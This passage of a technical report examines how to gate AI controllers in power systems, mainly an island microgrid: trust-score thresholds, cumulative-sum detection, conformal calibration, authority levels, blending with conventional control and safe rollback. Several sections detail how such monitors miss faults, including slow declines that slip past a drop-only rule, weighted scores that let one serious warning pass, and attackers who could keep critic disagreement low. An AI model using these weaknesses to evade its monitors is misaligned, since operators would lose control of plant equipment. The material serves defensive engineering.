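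This test would catch the slow decline that the rule from Shihab and colleagues missed, because that rule acts only when the score drops by more than 0.10 in one step. Suppose the microgrid's trust score normally averages 0.535 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then falls by 0.09 every minute. Over the first three minutes, the values of x are 1.8, 3.6 and 5.4. With k = 0.5, S rises to 1.3, 4.4 and then 9.3, so a limit of h = 5 triggers an alarm in the third minute.

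Raising the limit h reduces false alarms but delays detection. In the tables that the software company SAS publishes for k = 0.5, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm every 335 readings and takes 8.4 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A limit of 5 gives a false alarm every 931 readings and detects the shift in 10.4, and a limit of 6 gives one every 2,553 and detects it in 12.4. Each extra unit of h adds about two minutes of delay and nearly triples the time between false alarms. At h = 6, the microgrid would still have 206 false rollbacks a year. Cutting that to one a year would take a limit of about 11.3, according to an approximation that Bourazas gives, and the delay would then be 23 minutes. At full discharge, the battery would lose 19 percentage points of charge in that time.

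The table compares three rules the microgrid could use, with thresholds chosen to give similar numbers of false rollbacks. It assumes independent, normally distributed readings taken once a minute.

| Rule | False rollbacks a year | Minutes to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Minutes to detect a shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above 3.09 | 526 | 55 | 1.2 |
| Two in a row above 1.85 | 526 | 31 | 2.0 |
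| Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 565 | 10.4 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum detects the small shift five times faster than a single threshold does, but is slightly slower on the large one. Bourazas notes that engineers often run both together, which seems sensible here too, although their false alarms then add up.

Accumulating evidence over time cannot make up for a poor score. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested this by detecting when a language model starts making things up. With the same spacing between false alarms, switching from a simple scoring model to a more flexible one cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens (short pieces of text). Accumulating the evidence in a cumulative sum cut it by another 4.5.

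A delay that looks short can still be too long for the equipment. In the robot tests in *RESCUE* (2026), each monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the episodes where both times could be determined. That moment often came early, so randomly timed alarms were frequently late too. For the microgrid, the delay plus the diesel's five-minute start must fit into the time before the battery reaches its floor.

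### Successive scores resemble each other

The figures above assume that each reading is independent of the last, but trust score readings almost never are. The load at 18:01 is nearly the same as the load at 18:00, and a festival that causes the AI controller to make errors in one minute will cause errors in the next.

When false alarms cluster, waiting for several in a row loses most of its apparent benefit. Suppose the microgrid still has 526 minutes with false alarms a year, but each has a 50% chance of being followed by another. The alarms then come in about 263 clusters averaging two minutes. A quarter of the clusters last at least three minutes, so requiring three alarms in a row before a rollback still leaves about 66 false rollbacks a year. If the readings were independent, the same rule would produce one in about 1,900 years.

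Cumulative sums have the same weakness. Bourazas applies a test designed for one false alarm every 200 readings to data in which half of each deviation from normal carries over into the next reading. False alarms then come every 38 readings. The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones, and to run the test on the prediction errors. This restores the false-alarm rate if the model is right, but the model also predicts part of a lasting fault from earlier faulty readings, which makes the fault look smaller in the errors. With a carry-over of one half, a steady shift appears at full size in the first error and at half size in later ones.

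Regular oscillations are another case. At the Shandong plant, the water level in a heater swung around its alarm limit and set off 244 alarms in a day. Many of the swings lasted longer than 20 seconds, so Wang and Chen's default 20-second timer could not remove all the alarms, and their method had to adjust the timer to the length of the swings. The waiting rule for a gate on an energy plant needs to be tested on long runs of real, consecutive scores, because shuffled scores or simulated independent ones will make it look far better than it is.

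### Zhang's threshold for a distribution network

The cost rule requires a probability, and many trust scores are not probabilities. If a score ranks cases correctly, Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment. Zhang does this in simulation for an AI controller that sets generator outputs, battery power, capacitor banks and transformer taps in a local distribution network every hour.

The controller has an actor network, which picks the action, and several critic networks, which predict the action's long-run result. Each critic predicts a whole distribution of possible results, counting both operating costs and penalties for breaking voltage or loading limits. With dropout as well, the critics give B distributions for each action. The score is their disagreement:

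EU = (1/B) Σ W₂(P_b, P*)²

P_b is one critic's predicted distribution, and P* is the average of all the critics' distributions. W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which here compares two distributions quantile by quantile. If one critic predicts a result of exactly −10 and another exactly −14, the average is −12 and the score is 4. If both predict the same distribution, the score is 0, however wide that distribution is. A high score is bad, unlike a high trust score.

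Zhang tested this on two networks. The first is a 20 kV network with two substations, 153 generators (a third solar, the rest diesel) and ten 2 MWh batteries. The second is a low-voltage network with 907 connection points, 51 solar units, 102 controllable generators and 13 batteries, where the AI controller has to choose 286 values at every step.

To set the threshold, Zhang collects situations that the AI controller did not train on, such as load surges, solar dropouts and price spikes. Zhang compares the controller's long-run result in each situation with that of a reference policy treated as optimal. The situations where the controller did worse by three times the accepted tolerance form the critical set, and the threshold is a low quantile of the scores in that set. With a miss tolerance of 10% and 100 critical situations, the threshold would be roughly the tenth-lowest score, so about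 90 of the situations would score above it and trigger the fallback.

When the score reaches the threshold, an optimal power flow takes over. This conventional calculation finds the cheapest settings within the modelled voltage and equipment limits. It covers only the current hour, so it doesn't account for the benefit of saving battery charge for the evening.

The sensor-attack tests used the first network. The attacker could alter voltages, equipment readings, line loading and power exchange with the main grid, each within a small limit. Refining the attacks over more steps generally raised the score throughout the day when the attacker knew the AI model, and in some hours when the attacker could only query it. This is encouraging, but the attacks were designed only to make the critics predict worse results, not to keep their disagreement low. An attacker who knew about the gate would presumably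 try to do both. The tests also don't show how many attacks crossed a threshold.

On the second network, Zhang measured how well the trust score separates unfamiliar episodes from familiar ones. An ensemble of eleven critics scored 0.986 (0.5 is guessing) and wrongly flagged 5.8% of familiar episodes when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. A standard density estimate of the actor's internal features scored 0.977 and wrongly flagged 5.9%. An ensemble of five critics scored 0.979 but wrongly flagged 7.8%. The trust score is therefore barely better at detecting unfamiliar conditions than much simpler methods.

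The trust score is much better than the four conventional methods at finding harmful episodes. Its rank correlation was 0.61 with the loss of reward and 0.46 with the additional limit violations. For the conventional methods, the correlations were between −0.22 and −0.16 for loss of reward and between 0.04 and 0.11 for violations. These methods recognised unfamiliar episodes nearly as well as the trust score but were almost no use for predicting which ones would go badly.

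The closed-loop results are less comfortable:

| Miss tolerance | Episodes sent to the fallback | Excess violation cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

At the 10% setting, the fallback also recovered 90.7% of the lost reward. The AI controller kept control in only about a quarter of the held-out episodes at that setting, although Zhang describes the handovers as targeted. Sending a random 75.8% of episodes to a perfect fallback would remove about 76% of the excess violation cost, so the score adds only around 18 percentage points. At the 20% setting it adds about 26 points, so that setting looks better unless misses are very harmful.

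The high fallback rate follows from the threshold rule, which uses a quantile to fix only the share of misses among the critical calibration situations. The calculation excludes situations where the AI controller did well, so the rule does not limit false rollbacks. Zhang does not report how many of the handovers were unnecessary. The 10% figure is also not guaranteed to hold for new kinds of fault, such as a failing sensor or an attack, because the calibration situations all came from altered load, solar, price and net-load profiles.

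### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods turn a quantile like Zhang's into a guarantee about new cases. If 100 critical situations and a new one of the same kind are all equally likely to have any given rank by score, the chance that the new one scores below the tenth-lowest of the others is at most 10/101, or 9.9%. A threshold at that tenth-lowest score therefore misses no more than 10% of new critical situations on average. With only eight situations for calibration, the miss rate could be as high as 1/9 even with the threshold at the lowest score, so the system would always have to roll back to guarantee a miss rate of 10% or less.

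*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a conformal threshold in this way to limit misses in autonomous systems, and compares it with a threshold that balances misses against false alarms on the calibration data. The paper's reason for limiting misses is that missing an event is often worse than a false alarm, which is the same reasoning as the cost rule but without numerical values.

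Other designs limit false alarms by calibrating on good behaviour. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets a threshold for robots using only successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs will set off any alarm. With these designs, too little data can stop the monitor from acting. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan equipment maintenance, needs at least 99 calibration cases to guarantee a 1% false-alarm limit, because 1/(n + 1) must not exceed 0.01, where n is the number of cases. Its tests had 50, so the threshold became infinite and the monitor never acted.

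For the microgrid, guaranteeing at most one false rollback a year from minute-by-minute checks would require 525,599 fault-free calibration minutes. That is about a year's worth, and consecutive minutes do not count as separate cases. Treating whole days as cases is more practical. Nineteen fault-free days are enough to guarantee false rollbacks on at most 5% of days, but that still allows them on 18 days a year.

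*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also limits false alarms per episode, using accumulated evidence. The method monitors a learned function meant to certify a system as safe, and it limits the probability of any false alarm during an episode, however many checks the episode contains. By contrast, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check gives a 76% chance of at least one false alarm over a day of 1,440 independent checks.

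A trust score can meet a guaranteed limit on false alarms and still be poor at detecting problems. The false-alarm limit in *ConfGuard* holds even when the underlying prediction model is weak, but the monitor then detects less. A gate that ignored the AI controller and rolled back on a random 1% of days would also satisfy a 1% limit on false rollbacks.

All the conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. The future therefore has to resemble the calibration data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* states this assumption and notes that the calibration set lacks tasks the robot has never encountered. In *RESCUE*, one robot monitor set for 5% false alarms on validation data produced 26.5% when used under new conditions. The same increase in the microgrid's daily rate would raise the number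 of days with a false rollback from 18 to 97 a year. Another monitor in the same tests, based on disagreement between sampled actions, produced 2.3%, so such an increase is not inevitable.

A system can also meet a guarantee on average while performing badly in one season. In a simulation in *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), an AI system failed at three times the permitted rate in a group making up 5% of its cases, and stayed well within the limit in the rest. An audit of 1,600 cases approved the system 99.8% of the time. Checking the bad group properly required 312 cases from that group, or 6,240 if the auditor sampled from all cases. The microgrid's winter storms could easily be such a group, so there is good reason to calibrate on them separately.

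### After the plant or the model changes

A new version of the AI model needs a new threshold, even if the plant has not changed. Zhang recalibrates for every trained model because the raw scores of separately trained ensembles are on different scales. Using the old threshold with the new model could disable the gate or make it fire constantly. Engineers can reuse the stored plant situations, but they must run the new model on all of them and work out again where it does badly, since its weak points will be different.

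A change to the plant, such as new electric heating or an aged battery, takes more work to handle because the stored situations are out of date. The engineers need new data, and until they have enough, no conformal guarantee applies.

Waiting for failures to reveal a stale threshold is risky. *Conformance as a Distribution* also simulates a monitor that withdraws an AI system when its failure rate rises. When failures jumped from 2% to 20% of tasks, the monitor always detected the change, after 55 tasks on average, and total failures fell from about 220 to 41 per run. When failures rose from 2% to 8%, it detected the change in only 45% of runs, after an average of 490 tasks. The fallback failed in 1% of tasks, so after the larger jump it avoided 0.19 failures per task. Switching to it was therefore worthwhile only if its extra cost per task was below 0.19 times the cost of a failure.

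When a known change occurs, such as a new model version or a replaced sensor, it is safer to stop using the old threshold that same day. Slow changes like battery ageing happen on no particular date, so the threshold also needs to be recalibrated on a schedule.

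## How should the score change what the AI controller may do?

The simplest gate is a switch that gives the AI controller full authority when its score is above the threshold and none when it is below. Designers can also reduce authority in levels, so that the AI controller loses its riskier actions first. Another option is to blend the AI controller's command with a conventional one in proportion to the score. Hard checks are separate tests, each of which can block a command whatever the score is.

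Suppose the microgrid's AI controller wants to discharge the battery at 0.4 MW, a conventional controller wants 0.1 MW, and the trust score is 0.6. The designs then send different commands to the inverter:

| Design | Example rule | Battery discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Full authority above a score of 0.5 | 0.4 MW |
| Levels | At most 0.2 MW while the score is between 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.2 MW |
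| Blend | 60% AI command, 40% conventional command | 0.28 MW |
| Hard checks | Any failed check hands over to the conventional controller | 0.4 MW if all pass, otherwise 0.1 MW |

Designers can combine these rules, and several of the systems below do.

### Levels of authority

*GATE-DT*, the design for retail software, has four levels. At the first, the AI agent may do nothing. At the second, it may only give advice. At the third, it may carry out low-risk actions approved in advance, and at the fourth, it may act freely within the limits for each type of action.

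In the microgrid, the "low-risk" level might limit the AI controller to 0.1 MW of battery power instead of 0.5 MW. A faulty controller that starts at 30% charge would then take an hour to drain the battery to its 20% floor, compared with 12 minutes at full power. If the alarm is false, this restriction does less harm than a full rollback, so the gate can reasonably impose it on weaker evidence.

The advice level works only if someone has time to act on the advice. Zabolotnii treats human review as available only when a qualified person can finish it before the deadline. If nobody can, the system must wait in a safe state or stop, and it may never approve the action by default. A battery that needs a new setpoint every minute leaves little time for review, so this level suits slower decisions, such as whether to run the diesel generator this evening.

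There is little evidence on how much the levels themselves help. In an emulated online store with several disruptions at once, 1.9% of the actions that *GATE-DT* executed were unsafe. Keeping the agent at the top level, with the other checks still in place, raised the unsafe share to 2.5%. Removing the gate that enforces authority and hard vetoes raised it to 8.4%. In that setting, most of the protection therefore seems to come from checking individual actions. The full system also held up 4.1% of legitimate actions, compared with 0.9% for an agent without trust gating.

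### The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy

The scoring rule from Shihab and colleagues that served as an example earlier belongs to their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP) of November 2026. The policy keeps two numbers in memory, which are the current level (0 to 5) and a count of good readings. At each reading it computes the score g as before and then applies the first of these rules that fits:

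1. If g has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last reading, authority drops to the level that matches g, unless it is already lower. The count goes back to zero.
2. If g is at least 0.05 above the top of the current level, the count goes up by one. When it reaches three, authority rises by one level and the count starts again.
3. In all other cases, authority stays the same and the count goes back to zero.

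Shihab and colleagues ran TRAP on 100 synthetic traces generated without an AI agent. At interval 40 of 100, trust and stability fell and risk rose, which lowered the score by about 0.31 on average, and recovery began at interval 60.

They then repeated the test with the same total decline spread over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. For each version, they counted how many of the 20 intervals before recovery the policy spent at a higher authority level than the current score supported. The symmetric rule in the table raises or lowers authority only after three readings.

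| Decline spread over | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Authority never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

When the decline was gradual, TRAP left the controller with excess authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. In the two slowest declines, TRAP did slightly worse than a policy that never changes authority, because on five traces it had given the controller more authority before the decline began.

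This happens because, as described earlier, only a single drop of more than 0.10 can lower the level. In the two slowest declines, no single drop exceeded 0.094, so rule 3 kept the old level at every step. A limit below 0.10 would have the same weakness, since a slower decline could still stay under it.

The symmetric rule compares the score with the lower edge of the current level, so it responds to slow declines. But even when the score drops abruptly, the controller keeps excess authority for about 10 intervals, because the rule lowers authority one level at a time and only when the score is more than 0.05 below the edge.

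One remedy is to restrict authority immediately after a sharp drop and also after three low readings in a row. Shihab and colleagues suggest something similar but have not tested it. Suppose the microgrid's score again starts at 0.535 and falls by 0.09 a minute. Level 3 begins at 0.50, so with the same margin of 0.05, the AI controller would lose Level 3 after three readings in a row below 0.45. The next three readings are 0.445, 0.355 and 0.265, so it would lose control of the battery in the third minute. The cumulative-sum test in the previous section also raised its alarm in the third minute.

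### How fast should authority fall?

Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, propose a much slower scheme for telecom networks. It gives each software tool a trust score from 0 to 100, and a falling score moves the tool from "trusted" to "monitored", then "restricted", then "revoked". The tool can only move one step at a time. If its score falls from 80 to 20 at once, it becomes "monitored" and can still make changes to the network. By default, the scheme must then wait 24 hours before restricting the tool to reading data, and another four hours before revoking its access.

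The waiting times prevent a brief disturbance, such as planned maintenance, from causing a useful tool to be withdrawn. Such delays may be acceptable for software that recommends antenna settings, but they would be far too long for the microgrid, whose battery can go from full to its minimum charge in 96 minutes. Immediate restriction, as in TRAP, is better when the plant can reach a limit within minutes.

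### Giving authority back

TRAP is slower to restore authority than to remove it, but this hysteresis caused little delay in the simulation. The first promotion came an average of 10.7 intervals after recovery began, compared with 17.1 under the symmetric rule. Requiring four good readings instead of two delayed it by 2.3 intervals, and raising the margin from 0.03 to 0.07 delayed it by 3.4.

Some of these promotions may have been premature. Under TRAP, 55.5% of promotions after recovery began came while trust was below 0.60, compared with 48.0% under the symmetric rule. Shihab and colleagues chose 0.60 for the evaluation and did not validate it as a safety limit. But TRAP sets no minimum for trust itself, so a fall in risk can raise the score enough for a promotion while trust is still low.

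Hysteresis also makes the level depend on past readings. Shihab and colleagues constructed different histories that all ended with trust at 0.68, stability at 0.76 and risk at 0.16, which gives a score of 0.536. The policy was at level 0 after one history and at level 3 after another. If those final readings continued, the policy at level 0 would reach level 2 after about six more and then stop, because promotion to level 3 requires a score of 0.55. Two microgrids with identical readings could therefore give their AI controllers different authority indefinitely, so the level doesn't reliably show operators how well the controller is working now.

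A meaningful score is also hard to get while the fallback controller is running the plant. Software can keep running the AI controller in the background and measure how much its copies disagree, or how far its inputs are from the training data. But the software cannot test whether the AI controller's actions would have had the predicted effects, because the plant is responding to the fallback controller. The score may therefore recover without any new evidence that the AI controller's actions would work.

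Sharma and colleagues deal with this partly by requiring an operator's approval before a "restricted" or "revoked" tool can move up. For a revoked tool, someone must also have addressed the cause of the problem. A "monitored" tool can become "trusted" again after a period without anomalies. Some safety-envelope monitors instead restore authority according to the plant's condition.

### When a single score hides a serious warning

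A weighted score lets good readings compensate for bad ones. If trust and stability are both 1 in TRAP's formula, even the maximum risk of 1 leaves a score of 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6. That is level 3, so the microgrid's AI controller would keep control of the battery.

Zabolotnii examines a risk score, where higher is worse, that adds three warning signals weighted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and refuses an action when the total reaches 0.6. The weights and threshold come from a software vendor's introductory example for filtering messages. No single warning can reach 0.6, so one warning alone cannot cause a refusal, however serious it is.

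Suppose the microgrid used this rule with warnings for a frozen charge sensor (0.45), an unusual command (0.30) and disagreement between the AI controller's copies (0.25). A frozen sensor alone would score 0.45, so the command would pass. A second warning would block the command, but a frozen sensor may not make the copies disagree.

The alternative is to require every check to pass. Zabolotnii also counts an unknown result as a failure, so a check that cannot run blocks the action. He then proves when the two approaches are equivalent. If each warning is either on or off, and each one occurs alone in at least one case, the weighted sum and the hard checks make the same decision in every case exactly when

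0 < τ ≤ the smallest weight

where τ is the threshold for refusing an action. With the weights above, the smallest is 0.25. At a threshold of 0.25 or less, any single warning is enough for a refusal, which is how hard checks work. At 0.26, the warning with a weight of 0.25 passes when it occurs alone, although a hard check would block it.

Zabolotnii tested both approaches on AI coding agents that propose changes to files, not on energy equipment. He built 174 cases, half of them with a fault, such as a hidden password or a file path that led outside the permitted folder. Of the 87 faulty changes, 63 should have been blocked and 24 sent to a person. With the vendor's settings, the weighted sum admitted 56 of the 63 and all 24 of the others. Each of the seven it stopped had set off two warnings that added up to 0.70.

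The hard checks admitted none of the 63. They initially admitted seven of the 24 review cases, and Zabolotnii then improved a detector until they admitted none. That final result is weak evidence about new faults, because he made the change using the same cases.

Once Zabolotnii tuned the weighted sum to a threshold of 0.05, it made the same decision as the hard checks in every case, including two needless refusals. He tried all six ways of assigning the three weights at 19 thresholds each, or 114 settings. The 30 that matched the hard checks were those with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.25, as the proof implies.

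Neither approach can catch a fault that no detector flags. A separate AI model that had not seen the detectors wrote 124 new cases and labeled 79 of them faulty. The hard checks and the tuned sum both admitted the same 35 of those faulty cases. Some of the 35 were debatable, such as placeholder passwords that the detector ignores by design, but 16 were faults that the detectors should have caught.

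The tests therefore show that a badly chosen threshold is dangerous, not that weighted sums always are. *GATE-DT* provides some further evidence for keeping hard checks alongside the score. It multiplies its six trust measures instead of adding them, which penalises a weak one more heavily. Yet if cybersecurity scores 0.5 and everything else is perfect, the overall score is 0.5^0.30 = 0.81, still above the threshold of 0.80. A separate minimum of 0.82 for cybersecurity blocks the action. Removing only the hard limit on data age, while keeping freshness in the score, raised unsafe actions from 1.9% to 7.8%.

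Hard checks have drawbacks too. If three independent checks each give a false alarm in 0.1% of minutes, the microgrid would have false alarms in about 1,575 minutes a year, compared with 526 for a single check. Separate checks also miss cases where several readings are slightly worrying but none is bad enough to fail its check. A sensible compromise is to use hard checks for conditions that are unacceptable by themselves, such as a frozen sensor or a command that would break the 20% floor, and a score for weaker evidence.

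### Blending AI and conventional control

A blend avoids a sudden change from one controller to another. If λ is the confidence in the AI, between 0 and 1, the simplest blend is

u = λ × u_AI + (1 − λ) × u_conventional

Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, study a version in which the AI supplies forecasts, for example of how much energy arriving electric cars will need. At λ = 1 their "λ-confident" controller plans as if the forecasts were correct, and at λ = 0 it ignores them. They compare its cost with that of a controller that knows the future. Leaving out constants that depend on the plant, part of their limit on the extra cost is

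λ²ε + (1 − λ)²

where ε measures the forecast error. The λ²ε term is the loss from following wrong forecasts, and (1 − λ)² is the benefit lost by not fully using good ones. Raising λ reduces one and increases the other:

| Confidence λ | Perfect forecast (ε = 0) | Moderate error (ε = 1) | Large error (ε = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Best value, 1/(1 + ε) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

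The table omits the full result's cap on the extra cost, which depends on how large the forecasts are. Full confidence is ideal when the forecast is perfect but leads to a very high cost when it is badly wrong. The best value of λ never does worse than ignoring the AI, but choosing it requires knowing the forecast error in advance.

The same paper analyses a switch that follows the forecasts until their total error reaches a limit and ignores them after that. With a small enough limit, this works very well when the forecasts are either perfect or very poor. But it stops using moderately good forecasts almost immediately, and so loses the benefit a blend would keep. An on-off rollback has the same disadvantage when an AI controller is imperfect but still useful.

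Since nobody knows the error beforehand, Li and colleagues also let the software learn λ. At each step it picks the value that would have worked best so far. In the simplest case, with one quantity and no effects that carry over between steps, this is

λ = Σ(actual × forecast) / Σ(forecast²)

If the forecasts were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 MW and the actual values were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 MW, λ is 0.12/0.24 = 0.5. The forecasts were twice the actual values, so the controller now uses half of each forecast. In a simulation with one day of real car-charging data, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed λ chosen with hindsight. Its guarantee weakens when the forecasts or the disturbances change quickly.

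*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) removes that weakness for linear plants and extends the approach to nonlinear plants with operating limits. The error in a forecast of the next k steps is still not fully known until those steps have passed. If the microgrid used half-hour forecasts, it would take half an hour to measure each one's full error, and at full discharge the battery would lose 25 percentage points of charge in that time.

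### Two stable controllers can make an unstable blend

In the linear version of λ-confident control, λ changes only the response to forecasts. The conventional feedback, which corrects deviations that have already happened, is the same at every λ, so changing λ cannot make the plant unstable. The plant loses this protection when the AI supplies complete commands and the software averages them with another controller's.

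Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, prove that such a blend can be unstable even if both controllers are stabilising, meaning that either one alone would return the plant to its target. A small example shows why. Let x and y be two deviations from target, perhaps in the voltages at two points of a network:

| Controller | Next x | Next y |
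|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5x + 2y | 0.5y |
| B | 0.5x | 2x + 0.5y |
| Half of each | 0.5x + y | x + 0.5y |

Under controller A, y halves at every step. It pushes x up at first, but x then shrinks toward zero along with y. Controller B does the same with x and y reversed. In the blend, each deviation increases the other. If both start at 1, they grow to 1.5, then 2.25, and reach about 58 after ten steps.

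The proof covers linear controllers on plants with at least two such quantities and enough independent inputs. For any fixed blend, and almost any controller, there is a second stabilising controller that makes the combination unstable. The proof constructs this second controller specifically to cause instability, so it does not show how often real pairs would be unstable. But a neural network is hard to analyse, and testing it alone would not reveal whether the combination is unstable.

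Their remedy is to start at λ = 1 and only ever reduce it, which gradually shifts control to the conventional controller. They prove that this is stable if the real plant differs little enough from the linear model behind the conventional controller. The disadvantage is that the AI never regains lost influence. Unless the plant settles exactly at its target, λ keeps falling to zero, which amounts to a gradual, permanent rollback.

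The method was tested in a simulation of car charging based on records from a real garage. The AI controller had learned from four months of 2019 data, before the pandemic changed when people charged their cars.

| Test period | AI controller alone | Adaptive blend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 | −7% |
| February to May 2020 | 766 | 840 | +10% |
| May to August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 | +27% |

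The figures are average rewards, so higher is better. Before the pandemic, the blend scored 7% lower than the other controller, although the paper's main text describes the two as matching. On these numbers, the blend is worth using if conditions like those of 2021 apply more than about 22% of the time.

Blending also works badly for choices with no middle option. If the AI controller commands the diesel generator to stay off and the conventional controller commands it to start, the software has to choose one command.

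Blending also does not guarantee that the plant stays within its limits. Suppose the microgrid's battery is at 22%, the AI controller commands a discharge of 0.5 MW and the conventional controller commands the battery to stop. With λ at 0.5, the battery discharges at 0.25 MW and reaches its floor in 4.8 minutes, which is still before the diesel generator can start. Even this blend therefore needs a hard check on the battery's charge.

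## What does the system return to, and when is that safe?

When a gate withdraws the microgrid's AI controller, the replacement can fail too if engineers stored only part of it or if the plant has changed too much since they tested the replacement.

### What a stored configuration has to contain

A neural network's weights produce sensible commands only together with the software and settings around them. A validated configuration for the microgrid needs at least these parts:

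| Part | In the microgrid | What happens if a rollback leaves it behind |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained network that sets battery power | The faulty model stays in control |
| Software | The program that runs the network, and the gate with its threshold | The old model runs with a threshold meant for the new one |
| Input scaling | The factors that convert measurements into network inputs | The old model misreads its measurements |
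| Limits | The 20% floor and the 0.5 MW maximum | The old model works within limits it never had in testing |
| Sensor mapping | The data address that carries the battery's charge | The model may read another device's value |
| Network topology | The lines, loads and generators that the software treats as connected | The model may count on a generator that is out of service |
| Tested conditions | The battery capacity, load range and seasons in the tests | Nobody can tell whether the version suits today's plant |

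Input scaling is easy to overlook in a rollback. Suppose the previous version divided the island's load by 1 MW before passing it to the network, and the current version divides it by 2 MW because new electric heating has raised the peak. If the rollback restores the old weights but keeps the new scaling, a load of 0.8 MW reaches the network as 0.4, which meant 0.4 MW under the old scaling. The controller then plans for half the real load. Measuring disagreement between copies or distance from the training data would not reveal the error, because 0.4 is an ordinary input.

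The first six parts in the table can each be old or new, which makes 64 combinations. Engineers have normally tested two of them, the complete old set and the complete new one.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends treating rollback as a recovery procedure that engineers test in advance. The recovery package for an AI agent includes the versions of its tools and the steps for converting stored data back to the old format. Lonkar advises identifying, before an update goes live, any actions that rollback cannot reverse, and controlling them more strictly.

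### How validation expires

Suppose engineers validated the previous version of a microgrid's controller in spring, when the battery held 1 MWh and the diesel generator was available. By winter, the battery holds 0.75 MWh and the generator is out of service for maintenance. The stored files have not changed, but the version may no longer be safe to use.

A control rod position that gave a reactor 80% power yesterday can give a different power today, because the amount of xenon-135 in the core changes. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135, a gas that suppresses the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Xenon builds up for several hours after a power reduction, and operators compensate by withdrawing control rods. The effect is large in ordinary water-cooled reactors but negligible in fast reactors such as EBR-II, the reactor in the NAMAC tests.

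The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its international partners list process models that drift over time as a risk in their December 2025 guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. In *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI model that detects attacks on power grids can do well offline but become unreliable once the network's layout, operating modes or control settings change.

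Some changes matter more than others. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) trained battery controllers on two simulated networks, with 34 and 69 connection points, and then rearranged the connections. Performance fell only modestly. On the larger network, controllers that took the topology as an input broke voltage limits less than a plain neural network in every rearrangement, which is a good reason to keep the topology in the stored package.

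Conventional controllers may lose less performance than learned ones when conditions change. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) moved controllers from a fast simulator to a more detailed one. A simple feedback rule lost 4.31% of its performance and a predictive optimiser lost 6.94%. Every learned or prompted method except the paper's own lost more. The paper's explanation is that a rule that recomputes its action from current measurements has little to overfit, though it also has no way to improve.

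A stored version therefore needs a list of the conditions it suits, in a form that software can check. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) similarly requires designers to define and enforce the boundaries of an AI system's validated operation. If the microgrid's measured capacity falls to 0.75 MWh, the software should exclude a version that engineers validated for 0.9 MWh or more, even if that version performed well in the past.

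### Can the replacement cope from here?

Matching conditions are still not enough, because a suitable controller may take over too late. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, give a definition that also works for rollback. A fallback controller's recoverable set is

R(T) = {x₀ : x(t) stays within the limits for all t from 0 to T, and x(T) is in S₀}

Here x₀ is the plant's condition when the fallback controller takes over, x(t) is its condition t minutes later, and S₀ is a set of conditions that the fallback controller can maintain from then on. For the microgrid, S₀ might be the conditions in which the diesel generator is carrying the load and the battery is at 20% or more. A stored configuration is a safe prior state only while the plant's present condition lies in that configuration's recoverable set. Safety-envelope monitors use the same idea to supervise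 the plant directly.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) show how to choose between several fallbacks on this basis. Their test system is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Before deployment, they compute the positions from which each fallback controller can recover, separately for gentle and sharp bends. During operation, the software predicts where the AI controller's next command would take the robot, then looks for a fallback that could recover from there on every bend the robot might meet while recovering.

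If a fallback qualifies, the software allows the command and stores that fallback. If none does, the software blocks the command and switches to the stored fallback while it still works. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which would be fast enough for a microgrid controlled at one-minute intervals. It would be harder to compute the recoverable sets for every condition that matters, such as an old battery or a cold generator.

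### The charge needed for a rollback

For the microgrid's battery, the calculation is short. Suppose a fault makes the AI controller discharge at the full 0.5 MW when the island needs the diesel generator. Detection takes three minutes, as it did for the slowly falling trust score in the section on thresholds, and the generator takes another five to start. If the load needs the full 0.5 MW throughout, the battery supplies

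0.5 MW × 8/60 h = 66.7 kWh

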